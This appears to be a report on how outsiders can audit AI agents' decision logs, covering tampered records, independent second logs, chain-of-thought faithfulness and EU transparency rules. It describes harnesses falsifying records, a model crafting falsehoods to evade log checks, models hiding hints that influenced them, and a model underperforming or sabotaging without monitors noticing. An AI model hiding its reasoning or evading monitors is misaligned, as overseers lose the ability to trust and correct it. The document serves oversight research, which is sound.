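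Language models did this examination, assessing each property three separate times and citing a file and line for every judgement. A model from another company also found that no framework met the standard. Human checkers reviewed a sample of other judgements but none of these. The result covers only what the frameworks write themselves, so an operator could still have added an outside log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly criticises most agents for keeping a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

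Dai and colleagues used five coding harnesses in their experiment: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. Eight of the fourteen tasks recreated failures from real production systems with synthetic data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from public software projects. Each harness attempted each task twice, using Claude Sonnet 5, for up to seven minutes, which produced 140 runs. Separate software recorded the model calls, the programs started and the files changed.

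Three models then read the harnesses' records and tried to identify the fault the agent had worked on and determine whether the agent had fixed it. The researchers separately gave the models the failing test's output and the final code changes.

To test whether readers noticed tampering, the researchers made altered copies of 115 records, deleting one entry in 46, rewriting one in 28 and adding an invented one in 41. They refined the edits until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and altered versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro picked correctly 60.9% of the time, so some edits probably left slight traces.

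| Reader | Named the fault | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 79% | 37% | 10% |

The result for how well people named the fault comes from only 14 runs, with five people reading each. For tampering, three people judged each copy, and nobody saw both versions of a record. The participants were volunteers the researchers knew at their institution, so experienced auditors might do better.

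Gemini's 85% detection rate came with many false alarms. If an auditor gave it 100 records, five of them altered, it would flag about four of the altered records and about 40 of the 95 unaltered ones. The human majority would flag about two of the altered records and nine of the unaltered ones. An auditor could not rely on reading alone in either case.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own word. They put it at 87 to 96% of their quotations, but a mechanical check of who wrote each passage found 41 to 69%. Much of that was output the harness had recorded. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations came from material the harness hadn't written, all of it in the two files the researchers supplied. A record can therefore be good enough to diagnose a fault while offering little proof of what happened during the run.

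### Adding a second writer

Dai and colleagues placed their second writer at two points that a harness can't avoid to do any work. A proxy, a program that the model traffic passes through, logged every request to the model and every reply. Other software logged each program that started and each file that changed. As in the housing example, the checks ran in both directions, looking for items in this outside log that were missing from the harness's record and items in the harness's record that were missing from the outside log.

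The first test covered 28 runs of aider in which the researchers made the harness falsify its record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in the other 14 it added a closing statement that every test had passed. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it protected whatever the harness had written. The two checks against the outside log found all 28 falsifications.

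Later tests were closer to an auditor's position.

| Test | Falsified records found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harness falsified its record while running | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Edited copies, with checking rules developed on the same runs | 98 of 115 | Checked against the originals |
| Edited copies from new runs, read without the originals | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, with rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
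| The other two harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third row makes the method look better than it is. The rules need exemptions because harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the proxy, but the researchers added some of these exemptions after reading the records. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the checks flagged 37 of the 115 clean records.

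The result of 64 out of 66 is the best evidence because the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before those 84 GPT-5.5 runs. The checks also flagged every clean record when the researchers compared it with the outside log of a different run, so the absence of false alarms doesn't mean the rules were too loose to catch anything.

In one of the two misses, the researchers had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the final tool output of a run. That output never went back to the model, so the proxy had no copy of it. An auditor would particularly want to catch this kind of change, since the last test often decides whether people accept the work.

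The researchers also gave a model the checking rules and asked it to insert 100 falsehoods that would escape detection. None of its 65 attempts with newly written text succeeded, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. After a one-line change, the rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged two of 21 clean cline records.

In another test, the harness changed failed test results into passes before the model or the record received them, so the false result also entered the proxy's log. The log of programs still held the test program's exit code, a number showing whether it had succeeded. This revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarm in 14 ordinary runs. Extra evidence can make a reader's judgment less accurate if it repeats the same false result. Two runs ended with the fault still unfixed, and Claude Sonnet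 5 judged both correctly from the harness's record, then wrongly called them fixed after it also received the outside log.

### Gaps that nobody planted

The checks also found omissions in records that the researchers hadn't altered. In the runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls (9%) that the model had requested. The gaps affected 19 of 28 runs.

SWE-agent had rejected most of these calls. In 21 cases the model had requested several calls at once, and in 14 it had included an argument that SWE-agent didn't accept. Two cases remain unexplained. SWE-agent sent the model notice of the rejections but saved neither the calls nor the rejections in its record. An outsider reading that record could get a false picture of what the agent had tried to do, even if nobody was hiding anything.

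Across three sets of runs, 33 of 365 unaltered records contained a gap or a mislabelled entry that could mislead a reader. Because 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent, the rate can't be applied to agents in general. The results suggest that operators should check for ordinary software faults before looking for elaborate fraud.

### Predictions that failed

Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions for their later experiments before running them. They report that 45 held as written, 11 failed, and the other three held only in part or could not be tested. Several failures concerned the second writer. In the last test in the table, the checks found eight of ten invented entries in cline's records, below the predicted 85%, and five of seven rewritten entries in opencode's, below the predicted 90%.

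The total of 52 out of 56 in the same test includes a correction made after the fact. The scoring program registered in advance misread the format of opencode's database and found only three of eight deletions. It found all eight once the researchers decoded the format properly. Without the correction, the total would have been 47.

The researchers also asked models directly whether a record was a faithful account. They expected this to barely help Claude Sonnet 5 spot the invented closing statement, but it identified all 14 records that had one. It also called five of 13 honest records unfaithful. It suspected only seven of the 14 records with a missing reply, where there was no false statement for a suspicious reader to question.

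Giving readers the outside log helped less than the study's design suggests. The researchers measured the share of quotations supported by evidence beyond the agent's word. That share rose by 5.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and fell slightly for the other two models. Most of the benefit came from the mechanical comparison, so an auditor should run it before asking anyone to read the records.

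### Cost, privacy and collusion

In the laboratory, the outside log's proxy added only about 1.2 milliseconds to each model call. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the log needed 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, although the researchers' own version needed 2.78 times as much because it kept repeated copies. The housing agency already has a payment system, so its main expense would probably be staff time to investigate mismatches.

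The loss of privacy could be a greater drawback. A complete log of model traffic would create a second copy of the household's payslip, which a second group of staff might read. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields needed to check the claim, and limit who can access them and how long they are kept. To find unlogged cuts, the payment system needs the household number, the amounts, the time and the program responsible, but not the overtime figure.

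In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The receipt contains hashes of the request and response instead of their text. This would protect the household's details from strangers. But the housing agency, as the agent's owner, would hold the key, so the household or auditor would need the agency's cooperation to read the receipts.

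A second record helps an outsider check the first only if the same person can't falsify both. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes logs that the agent can read but not change. After each session, software compares these logs with the agent's own account. This protects against a misbehaving agent, but much less against an operator who controls the computer holding all the logs.

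Dai and colleagues likewise assume that the operator is honest, but they tested one way to relax this assumption by comparing the outside log with the model provider's own copies of the model calls. The provider had copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the log exactly. For the two harnesses tested later, it returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The households' banks could provide a similar check on the housing agency, because its director might be able to order changes to the decision log and the payment log, but not to the banks' records.

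Figuera's scheme also needs at least one of the services the agent uses to be honest. He acknowledges that services currently have little reason to issue receipts, and that an agent that never contacts a participating service leaves no receipts. A public agency could give services a reason by requiring receipts in its contracts.

### How far the laboratory result carries over

The 64 of 66 result comes from short coding tasks in an environment that one research team controlled. The team confined each harness so that it could reach the model only through the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. A deployed agent may use dozens of services, run for days and share accounts with people. Each extra route is another way for it to bypass the second writer, and each record format needs its own matching rules.

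The detection rate is also little evidence of how often real logs are false, because the researchers planted the alterations themselves. The study gives stronger evidence that two imperfect records can expose errors that careful readers miss in one, which is useful to an operator considering a second writer. I expect the method to work well for housing cuts, because both logs contain amounts and transaction numbers that a simple program can compare.

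Checking the log against bank statements would work less well for decisions that leave payments unchanged. If the agent wrongly rejects a request to raise a household's support, the bank statement looks the same as the month before. To find unlogged refusals, the auditor would need a list of the requests households submitted, kept by someone other than the team running the agent.

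## Do recorded reasons show why the system acted?

The payment system's log can confirm the cut of 3 March, but it doesn't record why the agent made it. Outsiders depend on text produced by the agency's software for the reason. A log could include every cut, with the right amounts and no later edits, and still give a false reason for each one.

### Four kinds of reason

"Reason" can mean at least four things in a log. For the cut of 3 March, they might look like this.

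| Kind of reason | Example | What an outsider can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Coded ground | "Code 12: change in income", chosen from a fixed list | The income in the household's previous entry |
| Rule and inputs | Income rule 7, basic pay 1,400 euros, overtime 700 euros | The text of the rule, the payslip and the arithmetic |
| Explanation written afterwards | A letter: "Your support is lower because you earned more" | The rule and inputs |
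| Chain of thought | The text the model wrote while it read the payslip and applied the rule | What the agent does when somebody reruns it |

Reasons coded from a fixed list are easy to count, and online platforms choose from such lists when they report to the EU's public database of moderation decisions. But these codes give little detail. For example, "change in income" would cover a pay rise, a second job or a misread payslip.

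When a formula determines the result, the rule and its inputs are the best evidence of why the system reached it, because an auditor can repeat the calculation. But the calculation explains only why 700 euros of overtime led to 480 euros of support, not why the agent read 700 euros from a payslip that listed 200.

Other tasks have no formula. Suppose the agency also lets the agent read case files and choose households for a fraud check. To learn why a household was chosen, the auditor has only the chain of thought and any explanation written afterwards, both of which a language model wrote.

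### Legible and faithful reasons

A reason is legible if its intended reader can understand it, and faithful if it matches what determined the decision. The letter in the table is legible. But suppose the household had earned no more than in the month before, and its support fell because the agency had started to count overtime and the agent misread the amount. The letter would then be unfaithful, and the household could end up looking for a pay rise that never happened when it should be challenging the rule.

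The log might instead hold the line `R7: 900-0.2*(1400+700)=480`. This is faithful to the calculation, since these numbers did produce the new amount. An auditor could follow it but many households couldn't, so the line's legibility depends on who reads it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four conditions. Suppose an AI agent refers a household for a fraud check and records irregular payslips as the reason.

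- Causal relevance: each step has to matter. If somebody replaces "the payslips are irregular" with the opposite and the agent still refers the household, that step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the decision has to follow from the reasoning. The condition fails if something else settled the referral and the model composed the reasoning to fit.
- Completeness: the text has to disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
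- Soundness: the reasoning has to meet proper standards, such as logic or the law.

The paper is inconsistent about soundness. It says soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then treats all four conditions as jointly necessary. For a decision log, soundness is better left out, because if the agent referred a household for a bad reason, the auditor needs an accurate record of that reason.

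### The Wikipedia bot dispute

Even very short reasons can change what outsiders conclude from a log. A dispute about Wikipedia's bots, which are programs that make routine edits, showed this some years before AI agents became common. Wikipedia's public history lists each edit's time and author, usually with a brief comment called an edit summary.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) examined article edits made between 2001 and 2010 in several language versions of Wikipedia. It treated reverts between bots, in which one bot undoes another's edit, as conflict. It concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", and newspapers reported widely on out-of-control bots.

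Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disputed this later the same year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. Both had volunteered on Wikipedia for more than ten years, and fights on that scale surprised them. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them in articles, from seven language versions between 2001 and 2016. They counted a bot's edit as a revert if it returned a page to its exact state before another bot's edit.

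The timing suggested that the bots were not fighting. The median revert in an article came 62 days after the original edit, and in 93.9% of cases the other bot never reverted back. Geiger and Halfaker then traced individual cases through discussion pages and approval records. In March 2013, for example, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Wikipedia had moved the links between its language versions into a central database, and volunteers had approved Addbot's task of deleting the old ones. The measure in *Even Good Bots Fight* would count this as an enormous conflict.

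The researchers classified the whole set by searching the edit summaries for more than 60 patterns of wording, each associated with a type of task, and checked random samples against the changes themselves. On English Wikipedia, about 49% of the article reverts maintained links between languages, and another 45% repaired redirects, the pages that forward readers to an article's current title. The researchers identified 1.39% as conflicts and couldn't classify 1.07%. Across all seven languages, they estimated that conflicts made up at most 4% of article reverts, and more likely about 0.5%.

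These percentages come from a different dataset, which includes years after 2010, when the data of Tsvetkova and colleagues end. Reverts between bots peaked in 2013, and much of the routine link removal happened in those later years. Both critics had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia. But they published their data and code, and they found the same pattern in older cases. In 2009, for example, two bots that seemed to be fighting over the title of the article on Japan–US relations were only updating a redirect each time a person renamed the article.

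Edit summaries can also be false. In July 2016, a bot called CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. Another bot kept restoring the text, and the two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. CyberBot II's summary for these edits was "Rescuing 1 sources", the phrase its developer had written for the intended task. Anyone relying only on the summaries would have counted the deletions as repairs. The error was visible from the text before and after each edit, which is another reason to log both values.

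The most useful summaries cited a source outside the bot, such as the discussion where volunteers agreed on a change. The housing agency could likewise cite the decision that introduced income rule 7, so readers could find out who made it and why.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

CyberBot II wrote a fixed phrase, whereas a language model composes a new account for each decision. These accounts can be far more informative, but they give the auditor no standard wording to check. Many developers trust them. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers that used chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on the text being a true account of the model's reasoning to support a method or a safety argument. So did 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

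Researchers often test whether a model's recorded reasons can be trusted by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

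Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out several steps of working that ended in 4. Researchers who traced the model's internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did, so an auditor can't assume a rate measured on one model holds for another.

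The measurement is uncertain. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Their results differed most for hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with users.

A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. The gap may also arise simply because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an operator that logs only the final answer loses much of the evidence.

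### What an omission means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests are too strict. The tests treat a chain of thought as unfaithful whenever it leaves out the hint, which assumes that a model's internal computation can be written out as a neat series of steps. The paper holds that a text can be incomplete without misrepresenting anything. That may be a fair way to judge a model, but it doesn't help the household much. If a surname was the deciding factor in a fraud check, a truthful account that leaves it out still hides the grounds for an appeal.

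METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, offered a more practical defence of chain of thought in August 2025. It gave models questions that they could hardly answer without a clue, and varied how much work the clue required. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, AI review of the model's reasoning also uncovered many cases of cheating.

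The two sets of results are compatible. A model can copy a hint such as "the answer is B" without working anything out, so the text may show no sign of it. Using a complicated clue, however, takes several steps, which the model has to write down.

This is only partly reassuring for the housing agency. The agent would probably have to work through an elaborate plan to get around the approval check in writing, but a surname could influence it without any written steps. An auditor who finds the surname in the chain of thought therefore has a good lead to follow up, but its absence is very weak evidence that the surname had no influence.

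### Readable text can mislead about what mattered

Even if the real cause is somewhere in the text, a reader may not be able to pick it out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a chain of thought contributed to the final answer. They had the model continue 50 times from each point in its text and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change it makes:

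$$A(s,a) = P(\text{same answer} \mid s,a) - P(\text{same answer} \mid s)$$

In one geometry problem, a model wrote two similar remarks about a possible error. One had no effect on the probability of its final answer. The other, about the position of a single point, raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

In the main test set, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Language models that tried to identify these steps by reading did poorly. The best reached about a ninth of the maximum score possible given the noise in the measurements.

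Training a model specifically for the task helped, but mostly when the answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better trained models ranked highest, 55 to 60% were important when the answer was wrong, compared with 8 to 16% when it was right.

In a related test, Du and colleagues gave a model 100 everyday moral disputes to judge. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained at least one reasoning step that affected the answer, compared with 15% when a cue favoured one side. The cue had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a chain of thought that mentions a cue can have little effect on the answer.

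These experiments used small models, mostly on mathematics. A step with no measured importance isn't necessarily false, and it can be essential to the argument yet leave the probability unchanged if the model would almost certainly have written an equivalent step anyway. But an auditor who quotes the most striking sentence in a transcript as the reason for a decision could easily have chosen one that made no difference.

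### When reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Developers increasingly measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor (usually another language model) can detect the causes of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for this in 2025. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three types. The first changes the model's input and tests whether the monitor can infer the resulting change in reasoning. The second uses problems with a known set of possible solution paths. The third uses questions whose answers have a known property, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model relied on that property.

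*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores tests that change the input as follows:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of successes attributed to the change}}{\text{smallest share the change must have caused}},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose a hint raises a model's successes from 60 to 80 in 100 runs. The hint must then have caused at least 20 of the 80 successes, or 25%. If the monitor attributes 16 of the 80 (20%) to the hint, the score is 0.20 divided by 0.25, or 0.8. A monitor that attributed every success to the hint would score the maximum of 1, so the score means little without a separate count of false alarms.

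Monitorability can fall from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, it could deliberately underperform or carry out certain sabotage tasks without the monitors detecting it. The model's system card, a detailed safety report, called the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

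These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show more about what Astra can do than what it normally does. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. If the housing agency moved its agent from Sol to Astra, an auditor who had come to trust Sol's recorded reasoning would have to test Astra's.

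Astra also uses a looped design, which runs the same layers of the model repeatedly before it writes each word, so more of the computation leaves no text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would take this design further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Their fear did not depend on the design having made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. A new design doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma, which drafts whole blocks of text at a time, was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, perhaps because it still wrote its blocks in sequence.

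### What an outsider can test

An auditor with access to the agent can test its stated reasons. Suppose the agent refers a household for a fraud check and gives irregular payslips as the reason. The auditor can replace the payslips with regular ones and run the same version of the agent 100 times with each set. If the referral rate stays the same, the irregular payslips weren't the reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes a test of this kind that changes the factors described as decisive in a chain of thought and checks whether the behaviour changes too.

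The auditor can also change a detail the agent didn't mention. If the agent refers the household in 60 of 100 runs under one surname and in 30 of 100 under another, the surname influenced the decision, even if the chain of thought never mentions it.

The edited file has to remain believable. A new surname that doesn't match the one on the payslips could itself trigger a referral. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem with tests that delete or reword steps in the chain of thought. After such an edit, the model may be continuing text it would never have written, and its answer may change for that reason alone.

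An auditor can test an agent's stated reasons without planting a hint by asking a question both ways round. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats it as a sign of unfaithful reasoning when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for each differently. For example, the auditor could ask whether household A's payslips are more irregular than household B's, and then whether B's are more irregular than A's. If the agent answers yes both times, at least one of its justifications is wrong.

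A newspaper usually can't run the agent or see its chain of thought, and even invited investigators may face limits on quoting raw reasoning. But anyone with the log entries can compare the stated reasons with the recorded rules and inputs. If the reason given in a letter for a cut is higher pay, the log entry should show higher pay than the previous entry. A simple program could check this for all 300 cuts in March.

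The same program could look for boilerplate. Identical wording isn't suspicious in itself, since 180 households affected by the same new rule should probably receive the same explanation. But suppose all 300 letters cite "a change in your circumstances", when 180 cuts followed the new rule, 70 followed pay rises and 50 followed somebody moving out. No household could learn from that reason what happened in its case, and the reason is false for the 180 affected by the new rule.

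### What European law asks of an explanation

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much people are entitled to know about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result.

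The Court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. In the terms used here, it must be both faithful and legible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result may be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

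This right concerns automated decisions, so an agency might argue that it doesn't apply when a caseworker approves each cut. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right when a decision affecting them is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if an official took the final decision. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reduce essential benefits. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

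Neither right requires the agency to hand over the agent's chain of thought. Three sentences would explain much of the 3 March cut: "Since 1 March we count overtime as income. We counted 700 euros of overtime from your payslip. Without it, your support would have stayed at 620 euros." The household could have compared the 700 euros with the 200 on its payslip and found the mistake the day the letter arrived.

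## Can outsiders find the entries they need in a very large log?

If the letter about the 3 March cut cites entry 4417, the household can ask for that entry and the agency can find it in seconds. A newspaper that wants to know how many other households lost support because of the new overtime rule has no entry numbers to cite, so it has to search the whole log and needs a way to check that the search found every case.

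### Finding one case and counting many

Suppose the agency publishes its March log without personal details, and 180 of the 300 cuts followed from the new overtime rule. If the log gives reasons only in free text, the newspaper might search for "overtime" and get 150 entries. Perhaps 130 of them are cuts under the new rule and 20 mention overtime only in passing. The search would miss the other 50 cuts under the rule because their entries say "extra hours" or "additional earnings". The newspaper would publish 150 instead of 180, with no sign that the number was wrong.

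A structured field, which accepts only values from a fixed list, avoids this problem. If every entry has a reason code and one code stands for the new overtime rule, a filter returns all 180 cuts and nothing else, as long as the agency assigned the codes correctly.

The newspaper also needs links between related entries. On 10 March, the agency corrected the household's support from 480 to 580 euros. If the correction doesn't cite entry 4417, a program that adds up the cuts will record a loss of 140 euros a month for this household instead of the lasting loss of 40.

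A correct count of cuts can still mislead if the number of reviews changed. If cuts rose from 100 in February to 300 in March, the new rule may have caused the increase, or the agency may have reviewed three times as many households. To rule out the second explanation, the newspaper needs the number of reviews, including those that changed nothing. It also needs dated documentation of the codes, because if the agency merged the overtime code into a broader "income" code in June, overtime cuts would seem to stop that month.

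Filters work for questions that the agency foresaw. For other questions, the newspaper needs either a download of the whole log or a query interface that lets its own program request totals and groupings.

### The EU's log of moderation decisions

The European Union runs a public log on a far larger scale. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that removes or restricts a user's content must send the user a "statement of reasons". Online platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Three years later, the database's front page listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in the previous six months. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. People were involved to some degree in the rest, so the database is only partly a log of automated decisions. "Automated"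 could also mean a language model or a simple keyword filter.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* documents every field. A platform must give the type of content, the category of violation, the countries where the restriction applies and the facts behind the decision. It must state whether it acted because the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms. It must also state whether automated tools detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

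Each statement has the date of the content, the date the restriction began and the time the database created the record. The first two are dates without times, so an outsider can measure delays in days but can't put two decisions from the same day in order. Each statement also has two identifiers, one from the database and one from the platform. The database rejects a second statement with the same platform identifier, which stops a platform from creating a duplicate when it resends a statement after a lost reply.

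Links between decisions are much weaker. The schema has no field for citing a related statement, so if a platform removes three posts and then suspends the account, an outsider sees four unconnected statements. The only content identifier the schema accepts is a product barcode, so researchers can't tell whether two statements concern the same video. It also has no field for a successful appeal or for the version of the moderation system. Without the version, a researcher who notices a jump in removals can't use the statements to connect it to a software update.

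### Four ways in

The Commission offers several routes into the database, and they suit different questions.

| Route | Period | Good for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Last 180 days | Finding individual statements | Shows the first 10,000 results and exports 1,000 |
| Query interface | Last six months | Counting and grouping | Needs an access token and returns at most 1,000 rows |
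| Daily files | 18 months under the written policy | Studying every statement | Very large downloads |
| Dashboard | Five years | Quick totals and charts | No breakdown by country or language |

The limits in the first row come from the European Commission's search page. The Commission's *Research API* describes a 1,000-row limit on the query interface. Researchers can still count statements beyond that limit, because they can get the total matching a query, or the total each platform submitted, without downloading the statements.

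Anyone who wants to study the reasons in detail will probably need the daily files. Storing all of them required 4.1 terabytes in October 2024, and another 5 to 10 gigabytes arrived each day, according to the documentation of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency database tools*. A university can store that much, but a local newspaper may struggle. The Commission also publishes lighter files, which omit the countries covered and the longest text fields, including the facts behind each decision.

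Each daily file comes with a hash, so users can check that they downloaded it correctly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that routine quality checks may change the database's content. Researchers should therefore publish the hashes of the files they used, so that anyone who repeats the study later can check whether they have the same data.

The European Commission's pages give different periods for how long the files stay available. Its *Data Retention Policy* (2024) sets a move to offline storage after 540 days for daily files, while its *Explore Data Overview* gives five years for downloads. In August 2026, the Commission's download page still listed 1,052 daily files, going back to the first day. The Commission has kept files available for longer than the 540 days in its policy, but a researcher planning a long study would be wise to keep copies.

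On 1 July 2025, the Commission revised the fields to match new templates for platforms' transparency reports. It added categories such as cyber violence, renamed "scope of platform service" as "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and dropped the category for pornography or sexualised content. Anyone counting statements in the dropped category would see the number fall to zero, though platforms hadn't stopped removing such content. The Commission's table matching old labels to new ones shows no direct successor for the category. The closest current label is an optional keyword, "adult sexual material", so a count based on it would miss every statement where the platform left the keyword out.

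### Thousands of identical reasons

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements submitted over ten days in November 2023, within weeks of the database's launch. The statements came from 16 very large platforms, including shops and app stores as well as social media, and Google Shopping alone submitted 52.2% of them. Platforms based 99.8% of the decisions on their own terms and 0.2% on the law.

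The field for the facts behind a decision is compulsory, but platforms mostly filled it with stock text. Google Shopping used one standard paragraph in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok used a single sentence, saying it had acted on its own initiative, in 98.5%. Facebook and Instagram used only two standard texts, one for content and one for accounts. The optional link to the rule or law behind the decision was empty 99.9% of the time. AliExpress often gave specific explanations, but mostly in Chinese, which few European users could read.

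*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the DSA requires reasons to be as precise "as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark, so each platform in effect decides how much detail to give. The paper tries to compensate by using language models to match the database's categories to clauses in platforms' terms. This could help a user find clauses that might fit a decision, but it can't show which clause the platform relied on.

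These weaknesses lasted beyond the launch period. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) both used the database to study moderation around an election. According to a later review of the research, they found broad categories and unused optional fields a year after launch. However, the statement sent to a user may contain more than the public copy, which leaves out personal data and information on how to appeal.

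### Differences between platforms

Even when the stated reasons are poor, the structured fields let outsiders compare platforms in ways that were impossible before. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) collected 156 million statements by eight social media platforms from the database's first two months. They report that TikTok made more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. The paper's rounded figures give a ratio closer to 250: 100.15 million decisions and about 150 million users for TikTok, against 270,000 decisions and about 100 million users for X.

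*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) covered 353.12 million statements by the same eight platforms over the first 100 days. Its totals give TikTok about 180 times as many statements per logged-in user as X. The gap is huge in all of these calculations, but its size depends heavily on how each study counts users and which weeks it covers. The database also can't show whether TikTok is stricter, hosts more content that breaks its rules, or just reports more of its moderation.

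The second study cast doubt on X's statements in particular. X classified 99.8% of the content it had moderated as "synthetic media", a category for material such as AI-generated images. It reported that it had made every decision on the day the content appeared and had never used automation. Trujillo and colleagues considered this very implausible. X also contradicted the claim about automation in its own transparency report, where it attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts to automated means.

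Some contradictions had more innocent causes. Snapchat marked several hundred statements as responses to "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities recognise for their expertise in illegal content, before any authority had appointed one. Snapchat had an internal programme with the same name. According to Facebook's transparency report, 93.94% of content removals were automatic, but Facebook marked none of its statements as fully automated. It may have classed these decisions as partly automated because people check samples of the system's work. A clear definition of "fully automated" in the documentation would have settled how to classify them.

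The schema caused some of the confusion. It had no way to show that a restriction applied to an account, so platforms chose the content type "other" and described accounts in their own words. The date field could then hold either the day a user posted the content or the day they opened the account. An apparent delay of several years could mean that a platform had ignored a post for that long, or that it had promptly suspended an old account.

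### Two reports of the same decisions

The July 2025 revision should have made such comparisons easier, because platforms now had to publish their transparency reports in a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first of these reports with all 630.27 million statements that the eight platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms, for which the counts in the two sources should match.

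| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
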